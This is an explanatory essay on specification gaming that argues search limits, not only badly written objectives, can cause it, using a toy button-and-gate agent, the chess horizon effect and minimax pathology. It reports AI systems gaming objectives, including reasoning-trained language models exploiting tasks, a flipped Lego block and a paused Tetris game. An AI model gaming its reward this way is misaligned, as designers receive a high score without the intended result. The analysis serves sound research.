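# How the planning algorithm itself, and not only the objective, produces specification gaming

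## How to tell a planner's failure from an objective's failure

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the person who set it wanted. Many well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. When a system trained or selected for reward behaves this way, people also call it reward hacking.

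*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a standard example in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues write that such behaviours come from a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning). Someone who builds learning algorithms could even take the flipped block as good news, since the algorithm found a new way to score. Blaming the specification is still the usual view. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-authored, gathers 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and explains the failures in much the same way, saying that the reward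 left something out or nobody spelled out a constraint.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models on tasks in eight settings where a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, and training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially on the same kinds of task. This increase doesn't fit neatly with the usual view that the objective is at fault. Stronger training may just find more of the flaws already in the tasks, or it may contribute something of its own, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

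A planner searches for actions that score well on an objective, but it looks only so far ahead, tries only so many candidates and often relies on a rough estimate of the score. Any of these limits can cause a bad result, as can the objective itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, makes the general point that an investigator has to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, and should not automatically assume the objective is at fault.

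### What a planner does

A reward is the number a system receives after an action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its score is usually the sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over several actions, to each situation. A value function gives the total reward expected from a situation onward if the system keeps following its policy.

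A planner is any procedure that picks actions or outputs by searching for a high score. A chess program contains one, and so does a translation system that searches for the most likely sentence. A training algorithm can also count as a planner, since it searches through policies.

Few planners can try every option. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) gives the example of speech recognition, where if English has 50,000 words, there are 50,000 to the power N possible sentences of N words. Planners therefore consider only some of the options, and they select them in different ways. Greedy search takes whichever next step looks best and never goes back. Beam search also builds its answer piece by piece, but it keeps several partial candidates at each step; the number it keeps is the beam width. Best-of-N, as defined in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), draws N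 complete candidates from a fixed generator and returns the one with the highest score.

Tree search starts from the present situation and works through each possible action, then each possible action after that, until it reaches its horizon. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which it counts rewards. At that point it either stops counting or uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb that replaces a calculation requiring too much computation. For example, adding up the pieces left on a chessboard is a heuristic for who will win.

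Many planners also replan at every step. They work out a whole sequence of actions, carry out the first one, discard the rest and plan again from the new situation with the same horizon. This lets them react to surprises, but it also means they are never committed to the later actions in a plan.

### Splitting the loss

Let U be the intended value of a plan, meaning how well it serves what the designer actually wants. The best plan is the available plan with the highest U. The exact optimum is the plan with the highest possible score on the stated objective. The chosen plan is whatever the planner returned. Then:

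U(best plan) − U(chosen plan) = [U(best plan) − U(exact optimum)] + [U(exact optimum) − U(chosen plan)]

The equation always holds because the term for the exact optimum is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket is the designer's loss due to the objective, which would remain even with perfect search. It can never be negative, because no plan is better for the designer than the best plan. The second bracket is the loss due to the planner, which arises when the planner returns a plan other than the exact optimum.

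A failure is objective-driven if the exact optimum would also have produced the bad result, and optimizer-driven if the exact optimum would have avoided it. A search error is any case in which the planner misses the exact optimum, whether or not that leaves the designer worse off.

The planner's contribution to specification gaming can be negative, because a weak search may miss a high-scoring plan that the designer would have hated and return one closer to the intent. Krakovna and colleagues note that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit, whereas a poorer one would have come closer to the intended outcome.

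If several plans tie for the top score but differ in U, the equation's split depends on which one is treated as the exact optimum. U is also rarely measurable outside toy environments, where the designers can define it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduces a suite of small test worlds, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that represents what the designers want.

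A difference between the two functions does not necessarily make the objective bad. Wahi gives the simplest case, in which the same constant is added to every true score. Every score is then wrong, but the ranking is unchanged, so a planner that picks the top candidate picks the same one as before.

### A button and a gate

In this example, an episode lasts at most 12 steps. The agent starts beside a button that gives p points per press. A one-way path leads from the button to a gate six steps away, and reaching the gate gives 20 points and ends the episode. At each step the agent can press the button or walk toward the gate, but once it leaves the button it can only walk. The stated objective is the total number of points. The designer wants the agent to reach the gate, so U is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The agent replans at every step, looking ahead to its horizon or the end of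 the episode, whichever comes first.

With p = 1 and a horizon of 5, no plan reaches the gate, so five presses beat any amount of walking. The agent presses once, replans, finds the same result and presses again, until the episode ends with 12 points. With a horizon of 6, the agent can plan as far as the gate. Walking there scores 20 and six presses score 6, so it sets off at once. With a horizon of 7, it can press once before walking, for 21, so it presses. It does the same each time it replans until only six steps remain, and then it walks. Its total is 26 points, which is optimal.

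| Horizon | p = 1 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | presses 12 times, 12 points | presses 12 times, 48 points |
| 6 | walks at once, 20 points | presses 12 times, 48 points |
| 7 to 12 | presses 6 times, then walks, 26 points | presses 12 times, 48 points |

At p = 4 the horizon makes no difference. Six presses followed by the walk earn 44, while twelve presses earn 48, because the last six steps earn 24 if spent pressing and 20 if spent walking to the gate. Any agent that adds up the rewards correctly therefore stays at the button. Walking to the gate becomes the better plan when p falls below 20/6, or about 3.33.

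For p = 1 and horizon 5, the exact optimum goes through the gate but the chosen plan does not, so the brackets in the equation are 0 and 1 and the planner causes the whole loss. For p = 4, the brackets are 1 and 0, so the objective is at fault. For p = 1 and horizon 6, the planner makes a search error that loses six points but causes the designer no loss.

A different kind of weak search can produce a negative bracket. With p still at 4, a planner that can choose only between "walk at once" and "press six times, then walk" picks the second, scores 44 points, and passes the gate. The brackets are 1 and −1. If "press twelve times" is added to the list, which an engineer would consider an improvement, the agent no longer reaches the gate.

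The example closely resembles an earlier one in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), where an agent always looks two steps ahead in a world where leaving later gives slightly more reward. At the first step, it plans to move along once and then leave at the second step for 2/3 of a point. At the second step, it again plans to move along once and then leave, so it delays forever and gets zero reward. An agent with a fixed lifetime, known in advance, avoids this because its end point stays the same as it approaches it.

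The same thing happens at the button if the planner has no information about the 12-step limit. With p = 1 and a horizon of 7, the best plan is always to press once more and then walk, so the agent keeps pressing until the episode ends and finishes with 12 points. Of the horizons in the table, only 6 still gets it through the gate. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning". In the experiments of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), one agent kept planning to take the small instant reward for one more step and then leave for a larger one, but it kept staying. A long horizon does not solve the problem in general, because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, for every horizon some task needs a longer one.

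### Which number is the objective?

All this assumes that we can identify the objective. That is harder with learned components, because a system may contain several numbers that look like scores. The objective is whatever the designer declares as the target, and anything the planner uses in its place is an internal estimate.

Suppose engineers train a network to predict human ratings and tell a system to maximize the network's output. The network is then the objective, even if it predicts ratings poorly, so if its top-rated answer is bad, the objective has failed. If the engineers instead make passing a set of tests the objective, and use the same network only to decide which half-finished answers to pursue, the network is an internal estimate and its mistakes count as planner failures.

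The agent at the button could also have a faulty map on which the gate gives a reward of 2 instead of 20. Even with p = 1 and a horizon of 12, it would keep pressing the button, because it would expect 12 from pressing and only 8 from going to the gate. The objective still assigns 20 to the gate, so the failure is optimizer-driven. If the designer had written 2 into the objective, the agent would behave the same way, but the fault would lie with the objective.

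By the same rule, the horizon here is a property of the planner, because the declared target is points over the whole episode. Lattimore and Hutter treat the horizon as part of what the agent cares about, which would fit if the designer had declared "points in the next five steps" as the target. Endless pressing would then be correct.

The mathematics alone does not always separate a planner's failure from an objective's failure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) say hacking is possible when the true reward ranks one of two policies higher and the proxy, the imperfect stand-in for it, ranks the other higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same form for a world model, a system's learned picture of what its actions will lead to. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies one way and the real environment ranks them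 the other way. The paper proves that one can restate any such case as reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function, though the reverse does not hold. When the mathematics leaves the question open, what the designer declared the objective to be settles which kind of failure occurred. The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs.

Recent robotics work shows how far apart the two numbers can be. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that pick the action sequence whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal. On one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the same measure of likeness was applied to real and predicted outcomes. It separated successes from failures at 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Under the rule, the resulting errors are optimizer-driven,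 because likeness to the goal was a sound target and the planner relied on a bad forecast of it. Jia and colleagues call them scoring failures, a name that seems to blame the objective.

### Three tests

The most direct experiment is to keep the objective and change the search, for example by lengthening the horizon, widening the beam, or drawing more candidates. If the failure disappears, the search was at fault. If a failure appears only once the search improves, weak search may have been hiding a bad objective. But a harder search over a bad internal estimate can also find more of the estimate's errors, which looks much the same from outside. Seeing no change is also weak evidence. The agent at the button behaves exactly the same with a horizon of 5 as with a horizon of 1, even though that is a large improvement in the search.

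A second test is to compute the exact optimum. This settles the question by definition, and for the button and the gate it can be done by hand in a minute, but for most real systems nobody can do it. Ng offers an easier substitute, the Optimization Verification test. Suppose a speech system transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The test compares the system's own scores for the two sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search missed a better-scoring answer. If it scores the same or lower, the scoring is wrong. The comparison sentence doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is better than what the system produced.

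Jia and colleagues ran a version of this test on their planners. When the task was to push a block into position, the planner failed 20 out of 64 times. In 17 of those failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates the researchers had recorded. On the robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than what the planner had already found.

Ng's lecture slides on debugging learning algorithms, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add a check for the estimate. One example is an autonomous helicopter at Stanford whose controller learns to fly in a simulator. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the simulator needs repair. Otherwise, the next step is to compare the controller with a human pilot on the stated cost function. If the human scores better, the learning algorithm needs work; if not, the cost function does.

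This shortcut can mislead. With p = 2 and a horizon of 5, the agent presses twelve times for 24 points. The known good plan, walking at once, scores 20, so by Ng's test the scoring is wrong. In a sense it is, because a bad plan outscores a good one. But the exact optimum, six presses and then the walk, scores 32 and goes through the gate, so a better planner would have fixed the problem. The test can also err in the other direction. If a known solution outscores the output, there is a search error, but some third plan, worse than both for the designer, might score higher still.

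The remaining test is to repair the objective and keep the search. With p = 4 and a long horizon, cutting the button's reward p to 1 sends the agent through the gate. With p = 1 and a horizon of 5, cutting p to 0 does not help, because the gate is still out of range. The test is useful when both faults are present, as with p = 4 and a horizon of 5. The equation attributes the entire loss to the objective, since perfect search would also press the button. But cutting p to 1 leaves this agent pressing, because its horizon is still too short to reach the gate.

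A successful repair is harder to interpret than a failed one, because a change to the objective can make up for a fault in the planner. In the earlier example with p = 1 and horizon 5, adding 2 points for every step along the path makes five steps of walking worth 10, against 5 for pressing, so the agent walks and passes the gate. Engineers often add rewards like this, a practice called reward shaping, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can change the optimal policy unless the rewards take a special form. Each reward must equal the change in some quantity attached to the situation, so that going round in a loop earns nothing overall. The shaping rewards that the boat-race agent collected by circling to hit the same targets did not have that form.

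### Gaming, or just bad play?

A sceptic can accept every number above and still object to calling this specification gaming. The agent that presses its button for 12 points could have had 26, so it did badly at the objective rather than taking it too literally. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which announced a master list of cases, likewise limits the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

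Some theory supports the sceptic's view. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a policy that stalls during training near a bad output. That output's proxy reward is higher than what the policy earned at the start but lower than what the best output would earn. This is equivalent to the button at p = 1. The paper classes this as a harmful error separate from reward hacking, which it associates with bad outputs that earn more proxy reward than the best one.

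But a behavior doesn't have to be optimal under the proxy reward to count as specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends toward higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum, and they note that some familiar examples are not optimal under the proxy. The Lego flip may be one of them. If the reward really is the height of the red block's bottom face, the arm would earn more by placing the block upside down on the blue one than by flipping it on the table, unless it discounts later rewards enough to make the quick flip worth more. It would be odd to stop calling the flip specification gaming for that reason.

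*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives two definitions that separate these failures. A policy optimized for a proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it also earns less than the base policy. Both definitions assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, as the points do here. In this example, the base policy can be an agent that tosses a coin at the button to decide whether to press it or leave. This agent nearly always gets through the gate in time. The agent with a horizon of 5 never does, so at p = 1 it is reward hacking even though the proxy is not hackable.

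The term "specification gaming" still needs a limit, or every blunder would qualify. A workable limit is to require that the planner picks the degenerate action because it scores, and that the score comes without progress toward the intended goal. If p is 0 and the horizon stays at 5, nothing within the horizon scores, so the agent has no reason to leave the button. The designer loses just as much as before, but this is plain failure rather than gaming. At p = 1, the agent stays because staying scores, and its score reaches 12 while the gate stays shut. Wahi likewise counts as gaming an exploit that raises the proxy without changing the quality of the work. The agent with a horizon of 6, which takes 20 of a possible 26 points and passes the gate, is merely suboptimal. A program that pauses Tetris to avoid losing is harder to classify, since the pause earns nothing and only holds off a loss.

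The sceptic is still right that the term "specification gaming" can mislead people about what to fix, because it suggests to most readers that the specification should be rewritten. For the agent at the button with p = 1, it is simpler to let the agent look one step further ahead.

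## Chess programs that give up pieces to postpone a loss

Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes gave up one piece after another to save a piece that could not be saved. The problem came from what the programs did when they could not search far enough ahead to reach a win. A badly written objective is an unlikely cause, because the programmers wanted wins, the rules of chess define a win exactly, and a program limited to legal moves can win only by meeting that definition.

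*Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) estimates that a chess position has about 35 available moves on average. A ply is one move by one side, so looking three plies ahead means up to 42,875 final positions, and six plies means about 1.8 billion. Pruning methods skip many of these positions without changing the answer, but the end of the game is usually still much too far ahead to search. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) therefore uses an approximate evaluation function in place of the unknown result.

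The simplest evaluation counts material, giving 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program plays out every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and evaluates each final position. It then works backward, keeping the lowest available score wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever the program is. This procedure is called minimax. The program plays the move with the best resulting score and replans after each reply.

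### A bishop and four pawns

Suppose White is a program that counts material at the last ply it searches. White's bishop is trapped, and Black will capture it next move. White can also push four pawns, one at a time, each creating a threat so serious that Black has to respond by taking the pawn. Each push loses White 1 point and delays the loss of the bishop by two plies. Nothing else on the board matters.

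Searching to a depth of 2, the program scores a quiet move at −3, because Black takes the bishop on the second ply. It scores a pawn push at −1, because Black takes the pawn on the second ply and the search stops before Black can take the bishop. The program therefore pushes the pawn. The lost pawn is then missing from every line it compares, so it faces the same choice on the next move and pushes another. It loses all four pawns and then the bishop.

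| Search depth | Pushes needed to hide the capture | Score reported for pushing | Points lost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | −1 | 7 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | −3, level with losing the bishop | 3 to 5, depending on how it breaks ties |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | −4 | 3 |

The number of pawn pushes needed to hide the loss is half the search depth, rounded down. Going from 3 plies to 4 therefore raises the number of pawns sacrificed from one to two, which are still worth less than a bishop. The sacrifices stop for good once the pawns needed are worth more than the threatened piece. For a queen, that would take a depth of 20. Marsland gives a similar example in which an 8-ply search might report a trapped queen as saved in exchange for four pawns.

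At a depth of 1, the search does not reach the capture, so the program has no reason to push anything and may well lose only the bishop. Searching one ply deeper makes its play worse, a small example of what researchers call search pathology.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this behaviour the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search.

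### Berliner's position

In the example above, the program counted material while its bishop could still be captured. Programmers already had a remedy, called quiescence search. When the regular search reaches its limit, the program keeps searching only captures, and in some versions checks and promotions, until the position is quiet enough to count material. With a regular depth of 3, the line "push, capture, quiet move" now continues with Black taking the bishop. The line's score drops from −1 to −4, so the program keeps its pawns.

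Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives a position in which this remedy fails. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black can trap it by advancing a pawn from c5 to c4. White also has a pawn on e4, and Black has a pawn on d6, a knight on f6 and a bishop on d7. The program searches three plies and then follows captures.

If White retreats at once, Black plays the pawn to c4. White can take that pawn with the bishop, but the quiescence search finds that Black recaptures. White has lost a bishop for a pawn, so the score is −2.

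If White instead pushes the pawn from e4 to e5, the pawn attacks the knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3. That is the third ply, and since no capture wins the bishop, the program scores the line at −1. Black can still trap the bishop by advancing a pawn to c4, but the quiescence search never tries this move because it is not a capture.

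The program therefore gives up a pawn, and a move later the bishop is in the same trouble. Berliner expected the program to give up its rook next for the bishop on d7, which gains time for another retreat to b3. By the piece values above, that trade loses 2 points, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, so smaller terms in the evaluation would decide between them. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

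All these cases are examples of what Berliner called the negative horizon effect, in which a program makes useless diversions to put off a loss. In the positive horizon effect, the program grabs a gain too early or times its moves so that a gain only appears secure. In one of Berliner's positions, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can immediately drive it away. A five-ply search has White exchange pawns, then rooks, and only then move the knight, so that it reaches the square on the last ply. The search ends before the pawn drives the knight away on the sixth ply.

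Another of Berliner's positions has a white pawn two squares from promotion. A program searching three plies pushes the pawn because Black must then give up a knight for it. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn's promotion to a queen and denied Black the chance to trade the knight for it. Berliner thought it unfair to blame the search, since even five plies would not reveal the better plan. The program lacked the knowledge that a gain already within reach might be worth more later.

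### Longer searches and selective ones

An early fix, which Berliner credits to Richard Greenblatt's 1960s chess program, was to search two plies deeper along any line that had just become the best found so far. In Berliner's position, this is enough to find the pawn advance to c4. But it only catches threats that take one move to carry out, and Berliner concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not solve the problem.

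*Horizon effect*, a programmers' forum thread by Bicknell, Nordlandia and Muller, includes a search log in which an engine's error shifts as the search gets deeper. The engine was playing a chess variant on a much larger board. At 6 plies, it found that its preferred move failed badly, scoring −18.37. It switched to a pointless sacrifice, after which the preferred move looked good again, at −12.40. It kept the sacrifice at 7 and 8 plies. At 9 plies, the search reached the original refutation again and the score fell to −23.38. The engine settled on a reasonable move after about 70 minutes.

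Scores also change with search depth for a reason unrelated to horizon errors. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that having the move is usually an advantage, so the score rises and falls depending on which side moves last. A change in score after one extra ply is therefore weak evidence of a horizon error.

*Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?* (McCracken, 1995) describes the argument, from a reader of the older literature, that deep searches cure the classic form of the horizon effect because the material thrown away eventually exceeds the loss, as in the last row of the table. It also describes a form with no such limit, in which White chases a valuable black piece around the board. Each move delays Black's attack without giving up material, so the delays never add up to more than the loss.

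Selective extensions, which search some lines deeper than others, deal with this more directly. The best-known kind adds a ply after a check. Hyatt (2006) explains why in *Re*, a reply on a chess programmers' forum to someone asking what the horizon effect is. A player in check has to respond to it, even when an enemy queen could be captured, so a series of checks can push the queen's capture beyond the search depth. Extending the search after each check makes this delay less effective. In the pawn example, if each push and its forced reply used no depth, the search would still reach the bishop's capture however many pawns White gave up.

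The chess machine Deep Thought's developers introduced singular extensions, which search deeper wherever one move appears far better than the alternatives. All such methods enlarge the search. Plaat notes that extending every capture can make it grow too much in positions with many captures, so some programs extend by only a fraction of a ply. Berliner's own program used the same rules for admitting moves throughout the search, which removes the border between regular search and quiescence search that the bishop line depended on. These repairs change which positions the program examines but not its objective of winning.

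### The exact optimum

A program that searched to the end of every game would not need an evaluation function, because the rules determine the result. In Berliner's position, it would search far enough past the pawn push to e5 to find that the bishop is lost anyway. It might still choose the push if the game had the same result either way, because it would score moves only by that result, not by how much material they lose or how long the game lasts. The clearest test is therefore a position where the sacrifices change the result.

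*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a position in which Black can win by letting White take a rook, and a modern program finds a forced mate in 14 moves. Many programs of the early 1980s tried to save the rook by giving up four pawns in succession, which left a draw. In a position from ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Black had an easy win, but a number of programs gave up pawn after pawn to delay the promotion of a white pawn, and reached a position in which White could force mate.

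If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the exact optimum scores 1 in both positions, which is also what the designer wanted. The objective therefore accounts for none of the shortfall. The planner accounts for ½ in Friedel's position, where the program drew, and 1 in the other, where it lost, so both failures are optimizer-driven. The delay resembles the paused game of Tetris, except that it must end when the program runs out of pawns to give up, whereas a pause can last forever.

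### Is the evaluation function the real objective?

One can reply that the program was maximizing material three plies ahead, not wins, and that the sacrifice in Berliner's position was the right move for that target. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, took a similar view in his reply to McCracken. He wrote that an exhaustive search maximizes the sum of a position's actual value and a random error, and is as capable of maximizing the error as the value. He counted quiescence search as part of the evaluation function, so he considered every mistake a chess program made to be an evaluation error.

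No correction to the piece values fixes this failure, although that would be the natural repair if the evaluation is the objective and therefore the cause. Raising the bishop's value in the pawn example can make the program give up more pawns to hide the bishop's loss. Lowering it below 1 stops the sacrifices, but then the program will trade a bishop for a pawn. A term that recognizes trapped bishops would help, but such a term is a forecast of the next few moves, which a better search could also supply.

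There is also a mathematical reason to treat the evaluation as an internal estimate. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), compare two ways of helping an agent that plans only H steps ahead. One adds an estimate L of the final situation to the rewards along the way. The other uses the special form of reward shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, with a bonus at every step equal to L for the new situation minus L for the old one. Without discounting of later rewards, the bonuses sum to

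[L(s₁) − L(s₀)] + [L(s₂) − L(s₁)] + … + [L(s_H) − L(s_{H−1})] = L(s_H) − L(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same situation s₀, so the two methods rank all plans identically. Sorg and colleagues also prove this with discounting. An evaluation function added at the end of a search can therefore change what a short-sighted planner does without changing which policy is best.

Sorg and colleagues note that a short horizon does no harm if the estimate L equals the true value of each situation and the planner makes no other approximation. This fits Berliner's diagnosis that the program lost the pawns through an interaction between its evaluation and its search depth, since either a better evaluation or a longer search could have saved them.

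A post in the forum thread *Hi... I'm working on engine research* illustrates the difference between a chess program's objective and its evaluation function. Mating with a bishop and knight typically takes about 60 plies. An evaluation that gave the exact result would score nearly every position along the way as a certain win, so a program searching 8 plies would wander without making progress. Exact scores would hardly be a defect if the evaluation were the objective, but an evaluation that guides a limited search has to distinguish positions that the objective treats as equal. Programmers judge their evaluation functions by the games they win, so winning is the declared objective and the evaluation is an estimate.

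### Modern engines

Engines running at normal strength almost never make the classic blunders now. Friedel gave a modern engine a thousandth of a second per move in the rook position, and it still won easily. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* calls tricking today's computers with the horizon effect "almost impossible". But engines still use the same basic design. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, a 2026 study of chess engines, found quiescence search in every engine in its main collection that reached meaningful strength. The 2026 release of Stockfish, which regularly wins the engine championships, still estimates the value of positions, using a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of them.

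The old behaviour returns when someone restricts the search. In another forum thread titled *Horizon effect*, from October 2022, Muller complains that engines weakened by a depth limit still make small sacrifices until a poisoned capture looks safe. Muller proposes that the engine remember any move whose score collapses at greater depth, and reuse the bad score when the move comes up again with too little depth left to check it. The engine would then sometimes miss a sacrifice that really did make the capture safe. Muller accepted this error as rarer than the original one, and as the kind a human would make.

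## Games and mazes in which deeper search chooses worse moves

The program with the trapped bishop played worse at two plies than at one because a sacrifice could push one particular capture past its horizon. Deeper search can also make decisions worse even when no capture is pushed past the horizon. Chess and checkers programs played better the deeper they searched, and nearly everyone assumed that this was true in general. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal each modelled minimax search mathematically and found that deeper search made decisions worse in their models. Researchers call this minimax pathology. The broader term lookahead pathology also covers planners that don't use minimax.

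### Nau's theorem

Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, considers games without draws, where every position is a forced win for one player. A decision matters only when the player to move has both winning and losing moves. In Nau's model, every such position has m winning moves and n losing ones, so a random choice is right m/(m + n) of the time. The program searches to depth d and rates the positions at that depth on a scale with finitely many values. The errors in its ratings are independent of one another and follow the same pattern for won and lost positions.

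The theorem says that for almost every evaluation function of this kind, and for all but finitely many values of m and n,

P(correct move at depth d) → m/(m + n) as d → ∞

In the theorem's infinite game trees, a program that searches deeply enough does no better than one that picks moves at random. Nau notes that cutting off such a tree anywhere gives a finite game with the same problem. In these finite games, decisions become more random as the search deepens, until it reaches the end of the game and every decision is correct.

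Deeper search chooses worse moves in these games because the backed-up values become equal. Suppose each position has two moves, the evaluation returns only "win" or "loss" for White, and each position at the end of the search has an independent 50% chance of being rated a win. If White makes the last move, the position before it counts as a win when at least one of its two successors does, so the probability is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. One ply earlier, Black moves, and White wins only if both successors are wins, so the probability is 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Repeating this two-ply calculation raises the share of wins to 65%, 77%, 90% and, after ten plies in total, 98%. Almost every move then has the same value, so the program has to break a tie at random.

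The share would have stayed constant only if it had started at exactly 38.2%. If it had started lower, it would have fallen toward zero, which also produces ties. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proves a more general version of the theorem and shows that this threshold approaches zero as the number of moves per position grows. With enough moves per position, even an evaluation that rarely assigns its top rating will end up assigning it to every position.

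### Beal's tree

Beal asked a slightly different question, which was whether a backed-up value is more likely to be correct than a direct evaluation. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, includes an edited version of the 1980 analysis. Every position has b moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. It is lost only if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. For the share of lost positions, k, to be the same at every level, it must satisfy

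k = (1 − k)^b

With two moves per position, k is 38.2%, the same number as Nau's balance point. Now let each evaluation at the end of the search be wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Backing up the values by one ply gives three cases:

| The two positions that the moves lead to | How often | Chance that the backed-up value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both won for the opponent | 0.618² = 38.2% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
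| One won and one lost for the opponent | 2 × 0.618 × 0.382 = 47.2% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both lost for the opponent | 0.382² = 14.6% | 0.1² = 1% |

In the top row, the player to move has lost, but a mistake about either successor makes the position look like a win. In the middle row, the program misses the win only if it misjudges the good move and also judges the bad one correctly. In the bottom row, it has to misjudge both. The average error rate is

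0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01 ≈ 0.117

so looking one ply ahead has raised the error rate from 10% to about 11.7%. Continuing the calculation gives 14.1% after two plies, 16.0% after three and 19.3% after four.

In Beal's approximate formula, when errors are very rare, each ply of search multiplies the error rate by 1.24 if every position has two moves, 1.97 if it has ten and 2.82 if it has forty, about as many as in a chess position. Beal called this result "disappointing" because minimax was plainly useful in practice.

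The ties Nau described also appear in this tree. The 10% error rate raises the share of final positions rated as lost from 38.2% to 40.6%, slightly above the balance point. Minimax amplifies this small excess, and after 18 plies about 99% of positions have the same rating.

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, point out that only the case in the top row makes the error worse. They expect every interesting game to contain such positions, because without them one of the players could never win. So even a game where deeper search generally helps probably has regions where it hurts.

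### Splitting a board

The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented a game that shows the effect in actual play. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or −1. One player divides the board vertically into b equal parts and keeps one. The other divides that part horizontally into b equal parts and keeps one, and they alternate until a single square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a −1. A natural way to evaluate a position is by the share of remaining squares that favour a player.

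Nau compared two ways of marking the board. In one, every square gets its mark independently. In the other, every move in the game tree gets a random value of 1 or −1, and a square's mark depends on the sum of the values along the path to it. Squares that share most of their path then tend to have the same mark, so neighbouring positions have similar strength. For each setting, Nau simulated 3,200 games and had the program choose between a winning move and a losing one, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the shares of correct choices in games that last seven moves:

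| Search depth | Independent marks, 2 parts | Independent marks, 5 parts | Related marks, 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 or 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the marks are independent and there are five parts, each extra ply of search up to the fifth makes the program play worse. At the sixth ply, the search gets within one move of the end of the game, and the program always chooses correctly. When there are two parts or the marks are related, deeper search helps at every depth.

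The objective here is to win, which is what the designer wants, and an exactly optimal player never picks the losing move when a winning one is available. The planner therefore causes all of the errors, even though they grow as it searches deeper.

But this is not specification gaming, because the losing move earns no reward that the designer forgot to rule out. The program picks it because the backed-up estimates contain too little information about which move is better.

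Since the fault is in the planner, a different planner can remove it. Wilson and colleagues wrote a version of minimax that tracks the probability of error along with each value. If searching below a position would give a less reliable value than evaluating the position directly, the program keeps the direct evaluation. In one of their examples, ordinary minimax searching two levels deep has a 17.3% chance of error. Replacing one unreliable value from the search with the direct evaluation reduces this to 9.1%.

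Wilson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 boards with independent marks, using an evaluation that was wrong 10% of the time. Of the three methods they compared, only theirs did not get worse with depth. But it requires knowing the evaluation's error rate and assumes that errors are independent, and they saw no obvious way to combine it with alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for skipping irrelevant moves. In a game where depth helps, ordinary minimax could search much deeper in the same time.

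### Why chess mostly escapes

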